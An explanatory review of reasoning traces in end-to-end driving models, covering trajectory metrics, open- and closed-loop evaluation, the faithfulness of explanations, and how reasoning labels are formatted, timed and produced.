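# Reasoning annotations for driving models, and whether explanations improve the planned trajectory

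## What an explaining driving model outputs and how its trajectory is scored

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor readings directly to a plan for the car's motion. Older self-driving systems split this job into separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, connected by hand-written interfaces. Since about 2023, a growing number of end-to-end models have first output a reasoning trace, a short text stating why the car should take the planned path, such as "a truck blocks the lane, so nudge left". They then output the trajectory, a list of points (waypoints) that the car should reach over the next few seconds.

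Developers want the text for two purposes, and it can serve one without the other. Reasoning might produce better paths, especially in rare situations that recorded driving hardly covers. It might also let an engineer or a passenger find out why the car braked.

Such a system is usually called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the design to inputs, a backbone, and an action head. The backbone is a large network pretrained on images and text, and the action head turns the backbone's internal representation into motion.

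### One prediction, from camera to path

The model described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a good running example because many later studies test it or its successors. In the paper's experiments, the model receives images from the last two seconds from two front cameras, one with a 120-degree view and one telephoto with a 30-degree view. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, the units a language model processes. The model also receives the car's own recent motion, called its ego state, and optionally a route instruction. Route instructions in driving datasets tend to be crude. Waymo's end-to-end dataset, for example, gives only "straight", "left" or "right" at a junction, without specifying lane changes or speed.

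*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces the fixed instruction that tells the model to output its reasoning and then the future trajectory. The backbone then generates the reasoning trace token by token. In the trace for one all-way stop, the model gave the stop sign and the oncoming traffic as the reasons for stopping, identified a black SUV and a white pickup truck as the vehicles to yield to, and ended with the car continuing straight.

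A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the trajectory. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of vehicle motion convert these into 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA chose to predict acceleration and curvature because training on raw positions picked up sensor noise.

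While it refines the path, the action expert reads the backbone's stored intermediate results for the whole sequence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes that sequence as containing the images, the ego history, the prompt and the trace. *VLADriveBench* (2026) likewise describes an action head that attends to both the visual features and the text. The trace is one of several inputs, and a network with this layout could learn to rely on it heavily, slightly or not at all.

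*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two other models that connect text and trajectory differently. AutoVLA generates its motion tokens in the same sequence as its text, whereas ORION passes a special planning token to a separate planner, which never receives the text directly.

### Learning from recordings and from rewards

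Nearly all of these models are first trained to imitate recorded driving. The network learns to predict a car's subsequent trajectory from its sensor data. The recording already includes that trajectory, so trajectory-only samples need no labelling, but a person or another model has to write the trace for each reasoning-labelled sample.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to reproduce target explanations and trajectories. Alpamayo-R1 encodes the recorded trajectory as 128 tokens and places them after the explanation in the same sequence. Training raises the probability of each correct token given the tokens before it, so the same loss covers both the explanation and the trajectory.

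In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for one scene, a reward function scores each, and training makes the better ones more likely, so no fixed target is needed. GRPO, the variant that most driving work uses, compares each output's reward with the group's average. If four outputs receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training makes the last more likely, with a weight of +0.3, and the first less likely, with a weight of −0.3. The reward can be anything a program can compute, including distance from the recorded path, collisions or a grade for the text.

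### Distance from the recorded path

The simplest way to score a trajectory is open-loop evaluation. The model plans once from a recorded scene, and a program compares the plan with the recording or another fixed reference. The car never drives the planned trajectory.

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points of the planned path $\hat{w}$ and the recorded path $w$:

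$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{w}_k - w_k\rVert$$

Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the last point only. If a plan's four points miss the recording by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 m, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 m and its FDE is 1.0 m. A plan that misses by 0.5 m at every point has the same ADE but half the FDE, so a reader needs both. The reader also needs the time horizon, because errors usually grow with it.

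Both measures count any difference from the recorded driver's path as an error. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane and the oncoming lane is empty. The recorded driver waited, but the model plans to pass, and the planned and recorded positions are 2, 6, 12 and 20 m apart after one, two, three and four seconds. The ADE is 10 m, although a driving instructor might accept either choice. A plan that follows the recorded path half a metre further to the right, and clips a cyclist as a result, has an ADE of 0.5 m.

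One common remedy is to let the model predict several trajectories and score only the best one. minADE6 is the lowest ADE among six predictions. It credits a model for covering more than one reasonable future, and it compares models fairly enough if all of them get six tries. But it overstates how well the model would drive, because picking the best trajectory requires knowledge of the recorded future, which a moving car does not have. For example, six predictions with ADEs of 0.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.0 m have a minADE6 of 0.5 m, while their average ADE is 2.0 m.

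A low ADE is also weak evidence that a model used the scene, let alone reasoned about it, when the data is mostly straight driving. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, reports that this describes about 75% of the scenes in the nuScenes dataset. AD-MLP, a small network that received the car's own motion but no images, reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on that dataset.

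### Scores for safety, and ratings from people

NAVSIM replaces distance with a short simulation. The model plans once, a simulated controller follows the plan for four seconds, and the other road users move as they did in the recording. The PDM score then combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

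NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Failing either normally sets the whole score to zero, but hitting a static object only halves it. EP is progress along the route relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC is a safety margin in time to collision, and C is comfort. A plan with no violations, full marks for margin and comfort, and 0.8 for progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92, which papers usually print as 92. Passing the stopped van no longer lowers the score if the pass is safe.

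The choice of scenes affects scores about as much as the formula does. On unfiltered data, a planner that holds its speed and heading scores 79, while human drivers score 91. After *NAVSIM* removed the scenes that this planner could handle and those where the human's path scored poorly, the planner's score fell to 22 and the human score rose to 95.

*WOD-E2E*, by Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), presents 4,021 twenty-second recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter. The researchers object that the PDM score needs annotated positions for every obstacle, which are hard to provide for a flock of birds, and that it heavily penalises leaving the road even when swerving partly off it is the sensible way to escape. For their rater feedback score, trained raters instead grade three different trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, and the model's plan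 receives the grade of a rated trajectory if it stays close enough to it.

A plan counts as close enough if it falls inside a box around the rated path at three and five seconds. For a fast-moving car, the limits are 1.0 m sideways and 4.0 m lengthwise at three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m at five. At walking pace, they are half as large. Outside the box, the score falls tenfold each time the error grows by another multiple of the limit. If the rated path scored 8, a plan that exceeds the limit by 10% at both times gets about 6.4. At 50% over, the formula gives 2.5, which the benchmark raises to its minimum of 4. The plan's final score comes from its best match among the three rated paths, averaged over the two times.

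This partly solves the problem of the safe alternative, but an alternative that nobody rated still gets the minimum score, the same as a plainly wrong turn. The score does measure something other than distance. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between ADE and rater feedback. The WayNet entry, for example, had one of the best ADEs but a lower rater score than most of the others.

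### Letting the model steer

In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output moves the car, and the next camera image depends on where the car ended up. A small early error puts the car in a position that isn't in the recording, and the model's next plan starts from there. Open-loop tests cannot measure how such errors compound, and neither can the PDM score's simulation, because the model plans only once. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. The second version adds synthetic follow-up images that depend on the first plan.

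Two closed-loop tests recur in the literature. Bench2Drive runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, a game-like 3D world with traffic that reacts. NVIDIA's AlpaSim reconstructs recorded streets and can render views from positions off the original path. In the Alpamayo-R1 tests on AlpaSim, the camera views changed as the car moved, but other road users replayed their recorded motion and did not react to it. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced reactive traffic and tools for closed-loop training in 2026.

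*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models tested in both open and closed loop. Across seven models, the rank correlation between displacement error and Bench2Drive's driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should mean better driving, but with only seven models this one is indistinguishable from zero. UniAD had the lowest displacement error but the second-worst driving score. The PDM score had a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight models. However, SafeDrive, a very cautious model, ranked third on the PDM score and fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly loses points. Eight models from different papers provide limited evidence, and a strong correlation across very different designs may not hold for the small gap between a model with reasoning and the same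 model without it.

### From driving instructors to reasoning models

Driving models were paired with written explanations before language models were used for driving. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a set of 6,984 dashcam videos with more than 77 hours of driving and over 26,000 annotated actions. Crowd workers who knew US traffic rules imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote what the driver did and why in separate boxes. The accompanying system had a controller that predicted acceleration and change of course, and a separate text generator that received the controller's output and then produced the explanation.

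Kim and colleagues already distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. They also conceded that their ground-truth explanations were often rationalisations, because an observer rather than the driver wrote them.

Question-and-answer datasets followed, such as DriveLM, which breaks a scene into linked questions about what is there, what it will do and what the car should do. Around the same time, GPT-Driver used a language model for planning, and DriveGPT4 generated plain-language rationales for its decisions. By 2025, several models generated their reasoning before the waypoints, reversing the order used in BDD-X. Three of them, Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA, entered Waymo's 2025 challenge, and Poutine won.

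Alpamayo-R1 came later that year, with traces in a fixed cause-and-decision format that NVIDIA calls Chain of Causation. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, at 34 billion parameters and dates the release of its weights to August 4, 2026. The model can output a trajectory, a trace and a meta-action (a short category such as "yield"), and it can also label other recordings and answer questions about the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 130 methods with some explicit intermediate reasoning. Language still dominates, but a substantial share now use predicted images, spatial sketches or compact internal states.

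### Three claims that need separate evidence

NVIDIA describes the outputs of Alpamayo 2 Super as "tightly coupled" and says developers can connect what the model observed to the action it selected. Such descriptions are common, and they combine claims that can be true or false independently.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the trajectory. The evidence comes from comparing models with and without reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1*, for example, reports a gain of up to 12% on hard cases. Such a gain doesn't show what any single trace does. Training a model to write traces might improve the features that its backbone extracts from images, and the trajectory would then improve even if the words had no effect during driving.

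One can check whether the explanation is right about the scene, for example whether a truck is there and blocks the lane, by looking at the scene alone, without the trajectory.

The claim that the trajectory follows from the explanation is a causal claim about the model. To test it, an experimenter has to change the text while keeping the images fixed, and measure whether the path moves. An accurate explanation can fail this test. The truck may be real and the path may go left, but the model may have planned that path from the car's existing drift and would have done so regardless of the text. An inaccurate explanation can also pass, at least in principle, if the model describes a truck that isn't there and swerves because of that description. Such a model is dangerous because its path follows from its explanation.

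In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn of a judge who trusts a prediction of reoffending that comes with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness, because their approval only shows that an explanation convinced them. If they are right, high ratings from people for a driving model's traces are evidence of plausibility, and perhaps of accuracy about the scene, but not of faithfulness.

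Reasoning-action consistency measures whether the manoeuvre described in the text matches the one in the planned path. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but Foutter and colleagues point out that a match is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the text and path can agree even when the model derives each separately from the same images.

Their strictest definition requires that the scene influence the path only through the trace, so overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. A usable driving model probably couldn't meet this definition in full, because a trace such as "nudge left" doesn't specify the distance in centimetres, and the action expert has to get that from the images. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree fits driving better. A trace might determine which side of the truck the car passes on,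 while the exact clearance is determined from the camera images.

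## Deciding what a reasoning label says and which moment it describes

A model can learn to connect an explanation with a path only if its training labels contain that connection, and in many datasets they don't. *Alpamayo-R1* lists three faults in earlier labels, with examples from published datasets.

Some labels don't specify an action. One describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ends with "Please be cautious." A driver can be cautious by braking, moving over or keeping the same speed. The label fits nearly any trajectory, so a model can't learn from it which one to choose.

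Other labels give causes unrelated to the action, such as "sunny weather" or "wide roads". These are usually true of the scene, but they were also true a minute earlier, when the driver was doing something else.

The remaining fault, which the paper calls causal confusion, arises when the labeller watches the whole recording. Suppose a traffic light is green at the moment the label describes and turns red two seconds later. A labeller who has seen the full clip may write "slow down because the light is red". The model receives only the images up to the labelled moment, so training pushes it to report a red light that its cameras don't show. At best, it learns to guess that the light will turn red and to state that guess as an observation.

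### One decision, its causes and a sentence

NVIDIA's remedy is the Chain of Causation format. Each label has a driving decision, a set of critical components (the causes) and a short reasoning trace that links the causes to the decision.

The labeller chooses the decision from a closed list of seven longitudinal options, which concern speed, and eight lateral ones, picking at most one of each, or "None". The longitudinal list includes following the vehicle ahead, yielding, and stopping at a fixed point such as a red light. The lateral list includes lane keeping, lane changes, turns and two kinds of nudge. An in-lane nudge stays between the lane lines, while an out-of-lane nudge briefly crosses a line and then returns.

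These decisions are coarser than meta-actions. A left lane change is one decision but may consist of the meta-actions "steer left", a brief "steer right" to straighten the car, and "go straight". Software assigns meta-actions ten times a second from the car's motion, whereas a decision describes what the driver was trying to do over several seconds.

The list of critical components is open-ended because no fixed list could cover everything that might make a driver brake. NVIDIA suggests categories such as road users, traffic lights, lane lines, the route and general driving conditions. The labeller records a component only if it directly influenced the decision. This can include weather, since fog may well be a reason to slow down.

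Two further rules keep the causes short. The labeller should prefer the immediate cause, so for a car waiting third in a queue at a red light, the cause is the stopped car in front, not the light. If the decision hasn't changed, the labeller should enter "None".

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the format for public recordings of roadworks with an even stricter sentence structure, in which every trace consists of a decision, the word "because" and the key factors.

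### Placing the keyframe

NVIDIA's raw recordings last 20 seconds. Each training sample covers the two seconds before a keyframe and the six seconds after it. The choice of keyframe matters because most moments in a recording contain no decision worth explaining.

In what NVIDIA calls reactive scenarios, the driver responds to a specific event, such as a braking car, a speed bump or an obstacle at the roadside. The keyframe is usually half a second before the driver's car starts to slow down, speed up or move sideways. By then the cause should be visible in the history, but the response hasn't yet changed the ego state. With a keyframe one second later, the model could detect braking in the ego car's recent speed and continue it without using the cause.

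A few events have their own rules. For a traffic light, the keyframe is the later of the half-second point and the frame in which the light turns yellow or red, so the label can't cite a change that hasn't happened yet. For a vehicle cutting in, the keyframe is when that vehicle signals or, if it doesn't signal, when it starts to drift towards the car's lane.

Proactive scenarios have no single moment of reaction. The driver may need to change lanes but have to wait for a gap, or may want to pass an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocks the way. Labellers therefore mark a range, from when the reason appears until the way is clear, and take keyframes from within it. One proactive scenario covers pedestrians who might cross but let the car go first. Such samples are probably useful because a model trained only on examples of cars braking for pedestrians could learn to brake for all pedestrians.

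Large-scale automatic labelling needs a rule that a program can apply, so NVIDIA places those keyframes where the detected meta-action changes. Taken literally, this rule puts the keyframe at the start of the reaction rather than half a second before it, so the ego state in these samples may already contain a hint of the answer.

### Keeping later events out of the explanation

Labellers need to see some of the later motion, because two seconds of history often don't show whether the driver will wait or pass. They can properly use that motion to determine what the driver did, but not to explain why.

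NVIDIA's labelling tool splits the work into two steps so that causes come only from the history. The labeller first watches the two seconds of history and lists the critical components. The labeller then uses the next six seconds to choose the decision, and writes the trace from the components already on the list. If none of them explains the decision, the labeller marks the cause as unobserved. For automatic labels, NVIDIA instructs the teacher model to take causes from the history only.

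Jiang and colleagues separate the labeling steps by limiting which images their teacher model receives at each one. The model receives three frames from after the keyframe when it classifies the decision, but not when it identifies causes. It then writes the sentence from text alone, so that it cannot add new details from the images.

The labels can't cite an object that appears later, but the car's future path still affects which visible object they give as the cause. The teacher also receives a list of visible objects, and a program marks each as "on-path" or "peripheral" by drawing a corridor around the car's recorded future trajectory. These marks may mislead the teacher, because a barrier that the car steered around can fall outside the corridor.

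*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) gives its teacher model the car's recorded path for the next five seconds, along with images from the last second, so that the teacher explains a known manoeuvre instead of predicting one. The paper reports that this made the explanations significantly more consistent with that path.

It also requires the teacher to explain whatever path it receives. Suppose the car will brake in four seconds for a child who isn't visible yet. The teacher can choose only among visible objects and might give a parked van as the reason. The label would pass a check for mentions of unseen objects and still be wrong. NVIDIA's half-second rule reduces this risk because the reaction follows almost immediately. Rowe and colleagues generated labels once a second throughout their recordings, which doesn't give this protection.

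### The stopped truck, labelled twice

An invented scene illustrates the structure. A car drives down a two-way street at 30 km/h on a sunny day. A stopped delivery truck ahead blocks the right-hand part of the lane, and the oncoming lane is empty. At 8.5 seconds into the recording, the car starts to move left across the centre line. At 12 seconds, a cyclist emerges from in front of the truck, and at 12.8 seconds the car brakes.

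After watching the whole clip, an annotator might write this free-form label: "The car is driving down a sunny street lined with shops. There is a truck on the right, and a cyclist is coming out in front of it. The driver should be careful and keep a safe distance."

The structured label's keyframe is at 8.0 seconds. The history runs from 6.0 to 8.0 seconds and the future from 8.0 to 14.0.

| Part of the label | Entry |
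|---|---|
| Longitudinal decision | None; the car holds its speed |
| Lateral decision | Out-of-lane nudge, left |
| Critical components | Truck stopped in the car's path; too little lane width beside it; oncoming lane clear |
| Reasoning trace | Nudge left across the centre line because a stopped truck blocks part of the lane and the oncoming lane is clear. |

The revised label omits the sunshine and the shops, and replaces "be careful" with a specific manoeuvre. It also omits the cyclist, who could not have been seen at 8.0 seconds. The braking can have its own sample, with a keyframe at 12.3 seconds and the cyclist in the history.

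However, the structure corrects only the text. The recorded trajectory in the first sample runs until 14.0 seconds, so it still includes the braking, and the model has to imitate a slowdown it could not have predicted from the images or the trace. Trajectory-only samples have the same problem.

The sentence also doesn't explain why the driver passed the truck instead of waiting behind it. That may have depended on whether the truck was unloading or queueing, and "stopped" could mean either. *CASCADE* (2026), a human-annotated dataset of causal links in driving scenes, acknowledges the same limit. Its links record why an action occurred but not why an alternative didn't, and they are expert judgements rather than results of interventions.

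NVIDIA compared the quality of free-form and structured labels by having GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, its causes and the link between them on 2,000 evaluation samples. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships. The test favours the structured format almost by design, since the free-form labels didn't have to state a decision or its causes. The result is good evidence that the structured labels meet their specification, but the test doesn't measure driving performance.

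### Checklists, image regions and imagined frames

The format in Rowe and colleagues has four steps. The model first answers yes or no to whether each class on a fixed list, such as pedestrians, construction or road hazards, affects the car's path. It then writes an explanation, chooses a meta-behaviour (a speed category and a command) and outputs the trajectory. The main argument for the checklist is that, in preliminary tests, yes-or-no questions produced much better labels than open-ended descriptions of critical objects.

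The label "nearby vehicle: yes" doesn't identify the vehicle. The command list also has no nudge command, so passing the truck has to count as lane following, a lane change or the catch-all category. Tang and colleagues say that staged formats in general can produce needless reasoning in easy scenes and too little detail in complicated negotiations, because their template is fixed.

The format has nevertheless spread. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four steps for its Curious-VLA model, with an explanation of about 100 words. Curious-VLA produces everything in one answer, whereas Poutine uses four rounds of question and answer.

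*GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies each relevant object in the text by giving the coordinates of a box in the image and physical facts such as distance, speed and heading, so it is clear which vehicle is meant. In the paper's worked example, a vehicle stopped 15 m ahead in the car's lane requires the car to slow down and follow, and another vehicle in the lane to the right requires care with lateral position. Together, these requirements lead to the decision to keep the lane and decelerate. Every such requirement must be based on at least one located object, so sunny weather alone can't justify a decision.

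This makes errors easier to find, since anyone can check whether the box contains a stopped vehicle. But the model also has to get more things right. During labelling, the distances can come from the dataset's own annotations, but in the car the model has to estimate them from its camera image, and a wrong "15 m" looks as precise as a correct one. Liu and colleagues also select the relevant objects by working backwards from the recorded trajectory, so their labels, like Poutine's, may name the wrong visible object as the cause.

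*MindDriver* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) inserts an image between the text and the trajectory. The model describes the scene and its risks, explains the behaviour and states a decision. It then generates a small image of the front view half a second into the future, and finally the trajectory. The image is meant to supply the geometry missing from a phrase like "nudge left", such as where a truck and the lane line will be.

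In training, the target image is the frame the camera recorded half a second later. Using this future frame doesn't cause the leakage described above, because the model has to predict the frame and the text doesn't cite it as a cause. Tang and colleagues warn that a realistic image may still have inaccurate geometry, and planning depends on the geometry.

Other designs instead shorten the text to a single meta-action or, as in *XCoT-VLA* (2026), to between two and six compact action tokens.

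### Changing only the format

Many of these papers compare their format with no text. Rowe and colleagues report a rater feedback score of 8.12 for a model trained with language and 7.94 for one trained without it. The language-trained model scored 8.08 when it also wrote out its reasoning during the test. Chen and colleagues raised the PDM score from 83.9 to 85.6 by adding the four steps, and Jiang and colleagues report that their roadwork labels reduced ADE by 9.0%. These gains could come from having any sensible text in training, so they don't show that one format is better than another.

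Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *DriveMA*. They trained models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on Waymo's recordings of rare situations, using either no text, open-ended reasoning, reasoning in fixed stages, or one meta-action for the whole five seconds. Both kinds of reasoning ended in a decision derived from the same meta-action labels, so the formats differed mainly in the surrounding text. The table gives each model's FDE at five seconds, in metres. In the last three columns, the models received the correct label instead of writing their own.

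| Before the trajectory | 2B | 4B | 9B | 2B, correct label | 4B, correct label | 9B, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 4.02 | 3.64 | 3.62 | – | – | – |
| Open-ended reasoning | 3.93 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 2.51 | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| Staged reasoning | 3.88 | 3.54 | 3.50 | 2.48 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| One meta-action | 3.62 | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.47 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

When the models wrote their own text, staged reasoning beat open-ended reasoning by only 2 to 5 cm. The researchers chose each model's best checkpoint on the same validation data, so differences this small may be noise. The meta-action beat staged reasoning by 26 cm in the smallest model, which is less likely to be noise, but by only 1 cm in the largest. Small models seem to have trouble writing or using long explanations.

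Supplying the correct label lowered the error by more than a metre in every format. A car could not have this label while driving, because it comes from the recorded future. The size of the drop suggests that making the right decision matters far more than how the text presents it. With correct labels, the two larger models did slightly better with reasoning than with a meta-action, so the longer text seems to contain something useful.

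Zheng and colleagues made the decision more detailed by dividing the five seconds into one-second meta-actions, which raised the number of different speed patterns in the training data from 4 to 221. The finer labels improved the path when the researchers supplied them, but not when the model had to predict them.

Liu and colleagues found much larger differences on their internal benchmark of blocked routes and road hazards. The driving score was 74.8 with no reasoning, 77.9 with coarse reasoning, 85.5 with located objects only and 90.1 with the full format. Locating the objects accounted for more of the gain than adding the interactions and decisions. However, 45% of the score, before safety penalties, depends on whether the car correctly passes or stops for labelled key objects, which is very close to what the full format describes. Nobody has yet shown gaps of this size between formats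 on a public benchmark.

The evidence for imagined images is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured the average distance error at one, two and three seconds on nuScenes, where most driving is straight. It was 0.99 m without reasoning, 0.96 m with text, 1.06 m with an image alone and 0.95 m with text followed by an image. Putting the image before the text gave 1.01 m. Adding an image after the text therefore reduced the error by only 1 cm compared with text alone, although the collision rate fell from 0.46% to 0.41%. Imagining the scene further ahead, at 1 or 1.5 seconds, made the distance error larger than with text alone.

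The content of the labels had the largest effect in the experiments. Training on the teacher model's text without filtering out its mistakes raised the error to 2.48 m, two and a half times the error with no reasoning.

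## Producing and checking the labels, and what they cost

After choosing a format and a keyframe rule, developers still have to produce hundreds of thousands of labels. They have used people, large general models, rule-based planners and driving models to do this. A person or model labeling a recording has to infer why the driver acted, whereas a rule-based planner can supply the actual reasons, but only for its own driving.

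### People

The human annotators in *Alpamayo-R1* follow the two-step procedure described earlier, listing causes before they see the later footage. At the start of the second step, they discard any sample in which the recorded driver did something illegal or unsafe, so that the model does not learn to imitate and justify such driving. The labelling tool plots the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turn signals, and shows the scene from above with lanes marked and boxes around obstacles.

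A different annotator then checks every label. Experienced auditors re-examine 10 to 20% of the labels, selected based on how well each annotator has performed. Both checks use the same list of rules. A label fails if it gives the wrong cause, omits a necessary condition or is circular, as in "the car slows because it needs to reduce its speed".

This check should catch careless work, but it can't show how often two people working separately would give the same reason, because the checker has already seen the first answer.

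*CASCADE* lets its expert annotators mark a cause as unknown when they can't identify one. They did so for 98 of the roughly 2,800 causes they labeled for the recording car's actions (about 3%), and for 237 of the about 890 they labeled for other road users' actions (about 27%).

NVIDIA considers human-verified labels for about 10% of the data essential, both for further fine-tuning and for testing the automatic labels. *CASCADE* lists this part of the data as non-public. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only 2,077 reasoning-labelled moments in NVIDIA's public driving dataset as of October 2026. Outsiders therefore have little data for checking the quality figures NVIDIA reports.

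### A teacher model

For large-scale labelling, NVIDIA used general models such as GPT-5, and DriveMind used GPT-4.1. NVIDIA's teacher model receives eight seconds of video at two frames per second, along with the car's trajectory, speed and acceleration, and the meta-actions that software has detected. It identifies the decision and its possible causes, ranks the causes by importance, and keeps only those that directly influenced the decision.

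The low frame rate keeps the video within the teacher's input limit, but it leaves only about four frames in a two-second history. A short cue, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, can fall between them.

The teacher needs the measured motion because general models are poor at estimating distances and speeds from images. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro numerical questions about the geometry of driving scenes, only 3.9% of its answers were within the allowed error. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes another way to help the teacher, by drawing object boxes or the car's trajectory onto its input images.

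Some teams use these labels without any human check. For Poutine, Rowe and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model, label two datasets this way, and Poutine still won Waymo's 2025 challenge. Unchecked labels evidently don't rule out a good planning score, though the explanations may still be poor.

Huang and colleagues added human review to a similar pipeline. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the labels with access to the recorded future trajectory. One expert then checked each label for the driving decision, and another audited the result. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with 84.69% of the decision labels but only 76.11% of the labels that judged alternatives, such as whether keeping the same speed would have been unsafe.

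Roughly one decision label in seven needed a correction or was too ambiguous to keep. The true share may be higher, because a reviewer who reads a fluent explanation first is likely to accept some that they wouldn't have written themselves. The researchers describe their labels as explanations of observed decisions, not a record of what the driver intended, and say human review can't eliminate the effects of hindsight.

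### A planner's own decision record

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by using a rule-based planner to drive. The planner's rules are explicit, so its internal values at each step are the actual reasons for its path.

The researchers used three such planners in simulation. IDM adjusts the car's speed to the gap ahead. IDM-MOBIL adds a rule for lane changes. PDM-Closed proposes several trajectories, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest. For each type of scene, the researchers used the planner that drove it best and kept a run only if the car completed its path without colliding or leaving the road. Extra code copied the planner's internal values without changing its computation. Another program turned these values into text with four parts: the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision.

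The dataset has 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios. Gao and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3.5-4B on the same trajectories, one with no reasoning, one with concise reasoning that lists the planner's decision at each step, and one with detailed reasoning that also describes how the planner reached each decision. The miss rate is the share of plans whose error exceeds a set threshold.

| Text before the trajectory | ADE at 3 s, three cameras | Miss rate, three cameras | ADE at 3 s, eight cameras | Miss rate, eight cameras |
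|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

Reasoning nearly halved the distance error, and the concise version achieved most of that reduction. The detailed version reduced the error by a further 1 or 2 cm, but was two to three times as long in the paper's sample answers.

However, these traces contain much more than a reason. In one example, where the car approaches a red light at 4.3 m/s, the concise trace already contains the forward part of the trajectory that follows it, up to rounding. The trace lists the distance to the light every half second, starting with 11.6, 9.4, 7.3, 5.4 and 3.8 m, and gives a deceleration for each step. Subtracting the later distances from the first gives forward positions of 2.2, 4.3, 6.2 and 7.8 m. The trajectory begins with 2.17, 4.27, 6.18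 and 7.78 m.

The model still has to derive those numbers from its cameras and recent motion, so the gain isn't an artefact. But much of it probably comes from calculating the stop step by step. A trace such as "slow down because the light is red" might help much less, and the experiment didn't include one.

Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction", which is true of the planner but not necessarily of the trained network. The network learns to reproduce the planner's text and trajectory, and could in principle derive each separately from the images. The labels can also include facts missing from the model's input. The red-light trace includes a count of 37 objects around the car, but the model in that example receives only three forward-facing views.

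The usefulness of a planner's true reasons also depends on how well the planner drives. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1 for simulated driving, the best planner scored 0.990 when waiting at a red light with no car ahead, but 0.526 when waiting for a pedestrian to cross. Relying on one planner can produce large errors. With IDM-MOBIL as the only teacher and three cameras, the model's average ADE was 3.17 m, compared with 0.19 m when the researchers matched planners to scenes.

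The method cannot use ordinary driving recordings, because they contain no record of the human driver's decisions. Gao and colleagues trained and tested the model entirely in simulation and measured how closely it copied the planner. It is not yet known whether the gain carries over to human driving on real roads.

### A driving model as the labeller

In its developer guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA offers the model as a labeller for other companies' recordings. The model writes one structured record per keyframe, with boxes that locate the objects it mentions. By default, it receives the car's recorded future path. If a recording has no such path, the sample code makes the model predict one and treats the prediction as the observed motion. A label produced this way explains what Alpamayo would have done, which may differ from what the driver did.

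An internal judge model compared Alpamayo's labels with expert annotations on 8,000 internal clips and gave them a similarity score of 0.652. Labels from Qwen3-VL 32B, a general model, scored 0.450. The 0.652 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two experts' labels would be. If experts scored 0.7 against each other, for example, it would be excellent.

The guide also reports the same two scores, 0.652 and 0.450, for a different task, answering questions about driving scenes. The two tests may share their data, or someone may have copied one pair of numbers into the wrong place. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, the labelling score deserves some caution.

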